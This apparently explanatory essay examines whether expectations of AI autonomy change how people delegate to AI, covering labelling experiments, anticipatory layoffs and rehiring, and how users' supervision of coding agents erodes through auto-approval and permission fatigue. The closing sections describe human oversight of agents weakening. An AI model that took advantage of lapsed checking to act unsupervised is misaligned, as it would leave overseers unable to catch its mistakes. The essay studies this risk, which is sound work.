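These answers show that a name can mislead people about how much a system can do. But Autopilot was already famous, so some respondents were probably thinking of news reports or Tesla's claims about its cars, not just the word's meaning. The survey also recorded people's opinions, not how they drove. Someone who tells an interviewer that it is safe to let go of the wheel may still hold it in traffic, or learn within a week of buying the car that it beeps when they let go.

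California's Department of Motor Vehicles took Tesla to an administrative court over its marketing. In December 2025 the department adopted the judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, and said it would suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days unless the company changed its marketing. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department announced it would not suspend the licence. The finding was about what a buyer would take the word to mean, so the department didn't have to prove that the name had caused anyone to drive less carefully.

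### An AI tool or an AI employee?

The best evidence on whether a label changes people's behaviour at work comes from an experiment by Wiles and colleagues. They gave 813 managers 20 minutes each to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers checked job descriptions, and finance managers checked budgets. The researchers told a random third of the managers that the documents were drafted with an AI tool. They told another third that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on their department's organisational chart, and the rest that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee.

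On average, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. It made a considerable difference only among managers whose employers already list AI agents on their organisation charts. The figures below are for that group.

| Outcome | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Share who asked for a further review | 50% | about 72% |
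| Responsibility that managers assigned to themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Responsibility that they assigned to the AI | 19% | about 27% |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. Both fell under the "AI employee" label. Managers were probably reading less carefully as well as trusting ALEX-3 more, because more trust alone would lead them to flag less but wouldn't make their flags less accurate.

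Their requests for a further review suggest the same thing. The researchers paid managers for requesting one if they had missed most of the errors, and penalised them if they hadn't. Managers in this group had done worse, so asking for help was partly sensible. But Wiles gives a less flattering explanation in Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, she says, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to think that Steve had made the mistake. On this account, the managers asked for a further review because the work no longer felt like theirs.

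This result comes from a small group, with fewer than 200 people, or about 60 for each label, if the 23% share held among those who finished the experiment. Wiles and colleagues also did not assign managers to companies with AI agents on their charts, so these managers could differ from others in ways that explain the result, although the researchers found no such pattern when they compared managers by AI use, industry or company size. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. The manager had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and managers might reasonably check a familiar assistant less. However, Alex the human had also been there for six months, and managers did not review Alex's work any less accurately.

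Summaries of the research have sometimes left out its main qualification. Three of Wiles's co-authors work at Boston Consulting Group, whose *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee, but doesn't mention that the effect was absent in most companies.

This experiment comes closer to passing the counterfactual test than any evidence from the history of automation, because the documents were identical and the labels were assigned at random. Whether the label led managers to hand over more depends on what counts as handing over. It did not change how much decision-making authority they recommended giving to AI, or whether they would rather spend money on AI or on new staff. It did change how well they did the checking that was still formally their job, which matters if a company relies on that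 check. The extra requests for review could make up for this where there is a careful second reviewer, but an insurer that has let most of its reviewers go might have nobody available to do the second review.

The result also suggests that a phrase like "AI employee" affects managers only when their company has made the arrangement official. It affected the work of managers whose employer had already put AI agents on its organization chart, while those who had never seen an agent on a chart apparently took it as a figure of speech. A company might therefore put agents on its chart because it expects them to work independently, and find that its managers then supervise them less closely. The agents would then have more independence in practice without any change in the software.

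### When a label makes people hold back

Calling an AI a colleague can also make people hand over less. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) is an interview study of how designers and developers use large language models. Participants described delaying, restricting or avoiding systems that were technically good enough when they couldn't establish who would be accountable for the results. This happened mostly when they expected the model to contribute to reasoning and decisions as a teammate would. One user researcher said that once a system starts to feel like a collaborator, it is no longer obvious who owns the outcome, and people get nervous. Participants were happier with an AI teammate for brainstorming, where a person would sort through the ideas afterwards.

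In both the interviews and the experiment, the language of teamwork blurred responsibility. People responded to this differently in the two studies, which may depend on who gets the blame. A designer who expects to answer for the AI's mistakes has a reason to be cautious with it, while a manager who thinks the mistakes belong to ALEX-3 has less reason to be. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that people who assess loan applications with an AI hold themselves more responsible for a bad outcome than people who work with a human colleague. This is compatible with the ALEX-3 results because it compares an AI with a person, whereas the ALEX-3 experiment compared two names for the same AI.

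Even the bare label "AI" can carry some authority. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) studied people who had to make a choice that an AI had supposedly predicted. The AI made no real predictions, and participants had no evidence that it could. Some still assumed that it could foresee their choice and took this into account when deciding. The effects were similar whether the researchers presented a virtual character, an assistant based on a language model or just the word "AI".

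*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how the way people instruct a machine affects honesty, not how descriptions of AI affect delegation. Participants reported the result of a die roll and were paid more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. When they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2", about 75% were honest. When they could only give the machine a goal, by setting a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in six were. A likely reason is that they could turn the dial towards profit without telling the machine to lie.

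This matters for AI agents, which by definition work towards goals. The experiment suggests that people may hand over things they would not do themselves once they no longer have to spell those things out. But Köbis and colleagues did not vary what participants believed about AI or its future, or give the same machine different names. A person with no expectations about AI autonomy could respond to the dial in the same way, so the experiment is evidence about product design, not self-fulfilling expectations.

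### Do people come to accept what seems certain?

If AI leaders persuade people that autonomous AI is inevitable, people might stop resisting it, or even start to like it. Psychologists call this adjustment *rationalisation*. It includes "sour grapes", where people decide they never wanted something they are unlikely to get, and "sweet lemons", where they find merit in something unwelcome that will probably happen.

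Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested both in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. They gave 288 people a supposed expert forecast of the result, which ranged at random from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush, and asked how desirable each man's victory would be. Republicans liked the idea of a Gore presidency more when they thought Gore would probably win, and liked the idea of a Bush presidency less when they thought Bush would lose. Democrats showed a similar pattern, though they warmed to Bush only modestly. People without a party did not adjust their views.

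In a second experiment, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. Students rated a large increase as less undesirable when it was more likely, but the likelihood of a small increase didn't affect their ratings. Apparently people rationalise an outcome only if they have something at stake.

This would suggest that employees who expect AI to transform their jobs would gradually come to terms with it. But Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that people can react the opposite way if the change might still be avoided. They told some students that their government would definitely lower speed limits in cities, and others that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. The first group viewed lower limits more favourably than a control group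 that read nothing about the decision, while the second group viewed them less favourably. In another experiment, Americans who read that a ban on using phones while driving was certain to take effect came to care less about using them. Those who read that the ban was very likely, but that there was a small chance officials would vote it down, came to care more. Neither reaction appeared when the ban was to take effect in India.

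The two sets of results aren't fully consistent. An 80% chance of higher fees made students more accepting, whereas a very likely ban made drivers more resistant. This may be because a ban takes away a freedom more obviously than a higher fee does. The later experiments were also small, one with 76 participants in three groups and the other with 258 in eight.

If Laurin and colleagues are right, people's reactions to AI autonomy depend heavily on whether they think it is certain or only very likely. Claims reviewers who are sure an agent will take over their work might look for the good in it, but the same reviewers might fight it if they learned that one competitor had kept human review and was doing well. A single visible exception could then have more influence than a long argument that the technology isn't inevitable. This extrapolates from research on speed limits and telephones, and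 people have more to lose when a change threatens their jobs. Laurin and colleagues also suspect that some changes are too sudden or too abhorrent for anyone to rationalise.

People may also come to accept a change after it happens. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) surveyed people just before and just after expected changes took effect. People rationalised the change more once it had begun, whether it was a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a ban on smoking in certain places in Ontario, or Donald Trump's presidency in the United States. They may partly have discovered that the change was less bad than they had feared, which would be learning rather than rationalisation. The size of the shift also varies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided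 Roe v. Wade, while the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage changed attitudes less.

For AI, this would mean that companies don't need to convince employees or customers before introducing an agent, because objections may fade once it is in place. Managers may then conclude that people were ready for the change all along, even though acceptance followed deployment.

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a related idea about AI by giving 2,440 American adults a text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the forecasts hardly changed people's estimates of when jobs would be lost, or their support for policies such as retraining and a basic income. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased their worry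 about losing work, perhaps because it was easier to believe. The forecasts differed in how soon the change would come, not in how certain it was, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a sense of inevitability leads to acceptance.

### From beliefs to institutional decisions

Critics of the industry often assume that talk of inevitability changes what institutions do. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that the belief that AGI is near attracts researchers and investors, and leads governments to delay regulation so as not to hold back their own firms. In this account, other kinds of AI research are then underfunded, which leaves fewer alternatives to the predicted future.

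Each step is plausible, but O'Sullivan doesn't compare what happened with what would have happened if the companies had talked differently. He also notes that since the mid-20th century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. For most of that time the promise did not come true, so repeating a prophecy is not enough to fulfil it. The AI Now Institute gives an example from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative meant to produce broad advances in AI. The expectation led to funding, but the programme failed even by its own standards.

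There is better evidence that optimism affects what people support. According to PsyPost, a survey experiment by Sarah Kreps and colleagues found that Americans sometimes support uses of AI that they don't trust. The belief that future versions would be more trustworthy helped explain this, as did the fear of missing out. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that Americans who read positive messages about AI's environmental effects became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. Neither experiment measured what institutions did, and the second wasn't about autonomy.

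*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to institutional decisions because it studies people who help to make them. About 2,000 British and American managers each watched one of three short videos. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then said whether they intended to adopt AI, promote it at work and hire staff.

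The productivity video had no significant effect on average, perhaps because over 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI. It made a difference mainly where managers and their teams had less experience of AI. The video about displacement made managers much less keen to adopt or promote AI. About two-thirds of those who saw it were less keen than the average manager who saw the neutral video, compared with the half one would expect if it had no effect. A forecast that AI will replace people may therefore be partly self-defeating, because it puts off the managers who would have to introduce it.

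The same video also reduced managers' intentions to hire, although by less. These were survey answers, and the managers may have acted differently later. But if they did as they said, the forecast would have led them to buy less AI and employ fewer people. Buying less AI would make the forecast less likely to come true, but employing fewer people could eventually make it more likely, as it did at the hypothetical insurer.

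## Do employers reorganise around AI before it can do the work?

Managers may not carry out the plans they describe to researchers, but many employers say they have already cut jobs or slowed hiring because of what they expect AI to do later.

### Cuts made in anticipation

In December 2025, Thomas Davenport of Babson College and Laks Srinivasan of the Return on AI Institute surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. According to Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39% had made low to moderate job cuts in anticipation of AI, 21% had made large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI that their organisation had put to use.

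The 2% covers only large cuts, so the fair comparison is with the 21%. About ten times as many executives had made large cuts because of what AI might do as because of what it was already doing.

By their own account, these executives would have kept more staff if they had expected less of AI. If they were honest about their motives, this meets the counterfactual test for job cuts, but not for delegation to AI. An insurer that dismisses a claims reviewer can give the reviewer's files to an AI agent, the remaining reviewers or a contractor abroad, or let them pile up. Delegated autonomy rises only if the agent gets the files, and headcount figures don't show whether it did.

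Executives have reasons to act before AI is ready. Work Forward cites a BCG survey of 604 chief executives, half of whom believed their job depended on getting AI right by 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports that more than half of the large organisations advised by the research firm Gartner had a target for savings through AI. Such a target is a promise turned into a requirement, in van Lente's sense. Dismissing people is a quick way to meet it.

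Other researchers have found much smaller effects. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 finance executives at American companies in the winter of 2025–26. Asked which roles AI would replace, 44% of companies named some and 50% said none. Adjusted to represent the whole economy, the answers implied that AI would reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026) puts this at about 502,000 of 125 million jobs. By the end of October, American employers had announced 121,401 job cuts that they attributed to AI, according to *‘AI rebounding’* (Hong, 2026). That is about a quarter of the expected number, although announcements leave out jobs that companies don't refill.

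The consultancy McKinsey has compared forecasts with results more directly. In its 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations that use AI expected it to reduce their headcount within a year. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that a year later, only 14% said it had. They found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys.

If expecting cuts were enough to bring them about, the second figure should have been closer to the first. Most respondents in 2026 were executives or senior managers, so many had some power to make the forecast come true. The failed forecasts did not make people more cautious, and 39% now expect AI to reduce headcount in the coming year. This may be reasonable, because AI has improved a great deal since 2025, but people could also just be repeating the same forecast a year later.

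### Why do the surveys disagree?

Other surveys give an even wider range of answers.

- KPMG asked 100 chief executives of large American companies about their plans for 2026. As Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports, 9% planned to cut jobs because of AI and 55% expected to hire more people because of it.
- Three central banks and Macquarie University surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries (American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes how). More than 90% of firms reported no measurable effect of AI on employment, according to People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs*.
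- In a survey by the magazine Chief Executive, 31% of companies said that they had already reduced headcount thanks to AI.
- The consultancy Mercer found that 99% of chief executives expect AI and automation to cause at least some job cuts within two years, as Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reports.

Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as a cut. Mercer's figure includes any reduction over two years, while the smallest reduction in McKinsey's answer categories is 3% of the workforce in one year. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, even the companies that expected AI to replace some roles thought it would reduce their employment by an average of only 0.55% in 2026, or five or six people at a company with 1,000 employees. The chief executive of such a company could answer "yes" to Mercer and "little or no change" to McKinsey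 without contradiction.

Survey answers also depend on whether the question covers AI that a company expects to use or only AI it already uses. A company might dismiss ten people because it plans to buy an AI agent next year. It would have cut jobs in anticipation of AI, like the executives in Davenport and Srinivasan's study, but it could also truthfully say that the AI it already uses has had no effect on employment.

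The samples matter too, because half of the companies in Baslandze and colleagues' survey have 118 employees or fewer, and large companies were more likely to expect AI to reduce their workforce. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the companies in KPMG's sample all have revenue above $500 million and few planned cuts.

Many of the sponsors sell something related to their results. McKinsey and KPMG advise companies on reorganising. Davenport and Srinivasan's institute is a research partner of Scaled Agile, which sells training. Its press release, in HRTech Cube's *Study*, stresses that companies do better when they train their staff and measure AI's value. The central banks and universities have the least to sell, and they found some of the smallest effects. Their surveys are probably the best guide to the economy as a whole, but a poorer guide to the big corporations where most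 of the talk about AI agents happens.

### Is AI the reason or the excuse?

Some of these cuts might have happened without any expectation about AI. Work Forward quotes the financial journalist Robert Armstrong, who points out that blaming AI sounds better than admitting that a company wants to protect its profit margins. Sam Altman, quoted in Angelo's *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (2026), says there is "some AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, alongside some real displacement.

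The best available figure on how often employers exaggerate AI's role in layoffs comes from a December 2025 Resume.org survey. According to People Managing People, 59% of hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs because it "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to financial constraints. This suggests that exaggeration is common. It doesn't show that 59% of layoffs attributed to AI had nothing to do with it, because a manager can emphasise AI when it was a real but minor reason.

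Counts of AI layoffs also combine job cuts with different causes. TechTarget (2026) reports that the tracking site Layoffs.fyi attributed more than 97,000 of this year's 127,000 tech layoffs to AI. The category includes companies that replaced people with AI, companies that needed money to invest in AI, and companies whose markets AI had disrupted. Microsoft and Meta, for example, have said that they cut jobs to free up cash. A company that dismisses marketing staff to pay for a data centre has not given their work to an agent. But its expectations of AI still caused the job cuts, because it would not have needed the money if it had expected little from AI.

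The share of job cuts that employers blame on AI has also risen quickly. *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) reports that US employers cited AI for 4.5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025 and about 21% of those they have announced in 2026. The number of cuts blamed on AI more than doubled, even though total cuts fell from about 1.2 million in all of 2025 to under 600,000 in the first ten months of 2026. Employers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, but the same pattern would appear if AI caused new cuts just as an unrelated wave of layoffs ended, such as the federal government's mass dismissals in 2025.

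Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Of the companies that had tried out AI or other autonomous technology, 80% had reduced their workforce. Those that earned high returns from the technology had cut jobs at nearly the same rate as those that earned little or lost money. If companies were cutting jobs because AI had taken over the work, there should have been more cuts where it worked well. So performance doesn't seem to explain the cuts. The remaining explanations are that companies expected AI to take over the work later, or that they used it as a pretext for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Gartner's comparison can't separate the two.

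The jobs companies cut could help distinguish those acting on an expectation about AI from those using it as an excuse. The former should cut the jobs they think AI will do, while the latter will cut wherever they can save money. The finance executives in Baslandze and colleagues' survey expected the share of routine clerical jobs to fall by more than 2 percentage points in three years, and the share of skilled technical jobs to rise. They had little reason to use their answers to impress investors, because the researchers don't reveal which company gave which answer. This pattern suggests that at least some plans to cut jobs reflect a real belief about AI.

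### What happened to companies that cut early?

Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh argues that laying people off in the name of AI is self-defeating. In *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (2026), Ma describes research that tracked American public companies over five years, using millions of employee reviews, financial reports, and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs. As companies announced more AI investments, they also announced more AI-related job cuts, and some cut jobs first to pay for the investment. On average, share prices hardly reacted to the layoffs.

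Ma attributes the disappointing results to frightened employees not using AI well. When employees mentioned AI in Glassdoor reviews, they were much more negative than in reviews generally, and fear for their jobs was the most negative theme. Their comments became sharply more negative after their employer announced AI layoffs. Companies whose employees felt better about AI were more productive. Managers were consistently optimistic about AI in about 10,000 calls with investors, but their optimism had no significant relationship with productivity.

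If Ma is right, the expectation that AI will soon replace people can be partly self-defeating, because acting on it makes AI less productive. But the link between sentiment and productivity is only a correlation. A company that buys a bad AI system will have annoyed employees and low productivity even if nobody fears for their job. The drop in sentiment after layoffs is better evidence because it has a clear starting point, although layoffs for any reason would presumably upset the remaining employees.

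Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, is the best-known case of a company that changed its mind. According to the outplacement firm Careerminds, it shrank from 5,500 employees to 3,400 and said publicly that AI could do all the jobs people do. Customers then became less satisfied and complained more. In 2025 Klarna began recruiting human customer service staff again, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that it had gone too far.

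Klarna's reversal was much smaller than people often suggest. It had shed 2,100 jobs, and it told Hong that it had since hired a "small number" of highly skilled people and that it needs human agents for complex and sensitive cases. Klarna seems to have corrected the most harmful part of its decision while leaving much of the routine work to AI.

Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted about 350 veteran engineers after its automated quality checks worked less well than it had expected. The hiring and promotions took place over three years, and many of the engineers were former employees, according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026). Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements would be enough. Jim Farley, the chief executive, credited the change with saving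 hundreds of millions of dollars on warranties and recalls.

Ford therefore overestimated what AI could do alone. Whether it had dismissed these engineers because of AI is less clear, since some of the 350 were promoted and the former employees may have left for any reason. Ford hasn't abandoned AI, and told the Associated Press that AI and its engineers' expertise are "a powerful combination", as Bussewitz (2026) reports in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*.

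### How common is rehiring?

In October 2026 SHL, which sells tests for assessing employees, published a survey about what it calls "AI rebounding". It had polled 2,036 employed adults online in June and July, 1,029 in the United States and 1,007 in Britain. About 19% of the Americans and 13% of the British said AI had replaced them and the same employer had later asked them to return. Of this group, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise before going back and 42% wanted guarantees about job security.

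SHL's 19% can't be right as a measure of the American workforce. It would mean about 24 million of 125 million jobs. Employers announced about 176,000 AI-related job cuts from January 2025 through October 2026, so these announcements would have to miss more than 99% of the cuts for the figure to be plausible. SmarterArticles describes the question as covering people who had been "laid off or replaced by AI", so some respondents may have been thinking of an ordinary temporary layoff. Others may have believed an employer who used AI as an excuse. SHL also counted invitations to return, not actual returns, and left out anyone still unemployed. The answers about pay and guarantees are some evidence of what such workers want, but the headline figure is little evidence of how many there are.

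Surveys of employers may be somewhat more reliable, but they disagree too. Careerminds polled 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous year. Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports that 32.7% of organisations with AI-led layoffs had refilled between a quarter and half of the roles, and 35.6% had refilled more than half. The staffing firm Robert Half found a much lower rate, with 32% of American hiring managers whose organisations had eliminated jobs because of AI saying they later had to reinstate the same or similar roles. Both firms earn money from companies that change their workforce, and Robert Half in particular benefits when employers decide they need people after all.

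When the managers Robert Half surveyed explained why they had brought roles back, 40% said the job needed knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace, and 38% said it needed more human oversight and quality control than they had expected. But 39% mentioned increased demand, which would have led them to hire even if AI had worked perfectly.

Bussewitz notes that it is hard to know how common such reversals are, partly because companies don't always announce them. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that the software company Visier found rehiring on the rise in its records of 2.4 million employees. Unlike survey answers, these records don't depend on people's memories, but they don't show whether AI was the real reason for a layoff.

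### Do early cuts deepen reliance on AI or expose its limits?

The hypothetical insurer cut staff too early and then had to rely on its AI agent. The examples of Klarna and Ford suggest that a company may instead discover what the AI can't do and bring people back.

Klarna and Ford could both see that something was wrong, because Klarna's customers complained and Ford could count what it spent on repairs and recalls. An insurer whose AI agent wrongly rejects claims might get no such warning. To refill the roles it cut, a company also needs people it can hire. In the Careerminds survey, 52.1% of human resources leaders said they had refilled roles within six months, when former employees are often still available and remember how to do the work. After several years, many will have found other careers or retired, and reversing the cuts will cost much more.

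Even quick reversals are expensive. People Matters reports that 42.4% of the organisations in the Careerminds survey spent about as much on rehiring as they had saved, and only about a quarter came out ahead. The remaining third spent more on new staff than they had saved. Gartner predicts that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the people whom AI has replaced, unless they plan their workforces better. If enough employers plan better because of this prediction, it could turn out to be wrong.

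Rehiring may also leave the most important gap, the training of beginners, unfilled. According to Gadget Review's *The AI Boomerang*, companies mostly bring back experienced employees and leave simpler tasks to AI. Beginners have usually learned the job by doing those tasks. An insurer that rehires all its senior reviewers in 2026 could therefore have nobody to replace them in 2036.

A hiring freeze is even harder to correct than layoffs, because the employer has no laid-off staff to call back and no announcement to regret. In an invented example, an insurer has 40 reviewers, loses a tenth of them each year and hires nobody, so after five years it has 24. If it then finds that it needs 40, and new reviewers take three years to train, it will be short of competent reviewers until year eight. During those three years, it will have a strong reason to let the agent decide more claims, even if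 the agent hasn't been shown to be reliable enough. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, 29% of executives were hiring fewer people in anticipation of AI.

Some evidence suggests that young people are already finding fewer jobs. Work Forward reports that Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found a 13% decline, which they later revised to 16%, in jobs for graduates in customer service and computer science, and that they attributed it to AI. Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet objected that half of the losses had appeared by June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. They thought it implausible that companies across the economy had redesigned their work around AI so quickly.

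The timing is a good argument against the view that AI had already replaced these workers, but a much weaker one against the view that employers expected it to, because a company can stop hiring right away even if it needs months or years to build AI into its work. The timing also fits a simpler explanation, which is that technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back anyway.

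There is still little direct evidence for the last step, from fewer staff to more autonomous agents. Researchers could test it by following companies that use the same agent, some of which stopped hiring, and counting how many decisions each leaves unreviewed after several years. For now, the main evidence is about what executives expect. In another Gartner survey, 27% of chief executives and other business leaders expected autonomous AI to make decisions with little or no human involvement, while about a third expected it only to help people decide.

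### The case for moving early

Davenport and Srinivasan advise employers not to base workforce decisions on what AI might do. They write that getting ahead of what it can deliver today "creates risk, not efficiency", in a report quoted in Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*.

A company that starts reorganising only once AI can do the work may start too late. KPMG's American head, Tim Walsh, told Axios that changing long-established processes takes time. Tinkoff and colleagues likewise think that an organisation's ability to absorb change increasingly limits how fast it can adopt AI. They found that nearly three-quarters of the companies that gain most from AI had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. The difference may be partly because successful companies can afford to redesign more.

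Recent measurements suggest that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If that continues, a company that takes 18 months to reorganise will finish when agents can handle tasks 32 times as long as when it started. A reorganisation based on today's agents would be out of date before it was complete. On this view, employers who act on a forecast are planning sensibly, and it would be a mistake to assume that AI won't improve.

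This argument supports preparing early much better than it supports dismissing people early, because redesigning work and training staff take years, whereas a company can dismiss people fairly quickly once it knows that an agent works. Yet many companies seem to be cutting jobs before they prepare. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, 60% of executives had already made cuts in anticipation of AI, while 58% of organisations had not trained their employees even in its basic use.

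The cost of a mistake also matters. Suppose that an insurer saves $70,000 by dismissing a reviewer a year early if the agent is ready, but loses $140,000 in wrong decisions and recruitment costs if it isn't. The insurer should then dismiss the reviewer early only if it thinks the agent has more than a two-thirds chance of being ready. If it can make the job easier to restore, for example by keeping good records and staying in touch with former staff, it can reasonably accept a lower chance.

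Hiring is the hardest case because a company can't wait to see what agents will be able to do. A reviewer who starts training today will be fully competent in three years, so the insurer has to guess how much help agents will need by then. If it expects them to need much less, it is reasonable to train fewer people. But training nobody would leave it relying entirely on that forecast, while training a few reviewers each year would cost relatively little and let it change its plans.

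## Why do people stop checking AI agents?

An insurer that keeps training people to review claims will have reviewers who can catch its AI agent's mistakes, but they may not look for them. A reviewer who once read every claim the agent prepared might approve most of them at a glance a year later.

She may have stopped checking because the agent has been right so often that close reading seems unnecessary. She may be tired of requests that are nearly always fine. The software company may have changed the default settings so that most claims no longer reach her. Or she may think checking is pointless because agents will soon work alone.

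Among the reasons people stop checking, only the belief that checking is pointless or temporary clearly comes from expectations about AI autonomy. Trust based on good experience is also a belief about AI, but it comes from the agent's record, and the person checking would have developed it even if nobody had made any predictions. People can also stop checking because they are tired, whatever they believe about AI. The software's maker chooses the default setting, and may or may not base that choice on a forecast. The insurer's records would look the same in every case, so a drop in checking doesn't by itself show that a prophecy is fulfilling itself.

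### How supervision changes with experience

Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming, where agents spread first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them in Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings.

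People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

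Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they switch from approving each step to interrupting the agent when something goes wrong. Beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step. If so, the rise in automatic approval overstates how much oversight people have given up. But many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

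The difference between beginners and experienced users may not be due to experience. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Some probably also took a while to find a setting they would have chosen on the first day.

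Anthropic examined about a million actions by agents that its customers had built and found that people supervised complex work less than simple work. In the simplest tasks, 87% of actions showed some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a human when they didn't. Approving hundreds of steps one at a time is tedious, so people may give the least supervision to tasks where the most could go wrong.

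### Deployment overhang

The study also measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and that figure hardly changed. But the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

They grew smoothly, even though Anthropic released new models during that time. If better models had been the only cause, the length should have jumped with each release. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than they exercised, and calls this gap a *deployment overhang*. The hypothetical insurer has the reverse problem, because its agent has more autonomy than its capability supports.

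Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff were giving the agent more freedom and getting better results, although better models may explain both.

Anthropic also mentions METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that it isn't directly comparable to the 45-minute turn, because METR measures how long a task would take a person and Anthropic measures how long the agent worked. An agent that does five hours' worth of human work in 45 minutes has no unused autonomy by METR's measure. And since the agent fails at half the tasks of that length, users who stop it early may be giving it about as much autonomy as its reliability justifies.

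The smooth growth doesn't show that expectations were responsible either. People need time to discover what a new model can do, so a sudden improvement in capability can increase trust gradually. The product was also improving daily, and users may have been trying more ambitious tasks. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. If so, the length of the longest turns can change considerably without any change in people's expectations about the future of AI.

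The study did not measure what users expected, so it can't show whether a user gave an agent more freedom because it had done well or because the user had heard that agents would soon need no supervision. If agents can handle more autonomy than users currently give them, a user who acted on that expectation would probably be pleased with the results. The expectation would then have raised delegated autonomy without pushing it beyond what the agent could handle.

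### Approving without reading

Fatigue can reduce oversight even if people's trust in an agent stays the same. Suppose a developer gets 100 permission requests a day, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take 50 minutes a day. A developer who approves every request without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time, but will let through one dangerous action every ten working days on average.

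For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. Another said they read nothing when they had only three hours left to deliver the work.

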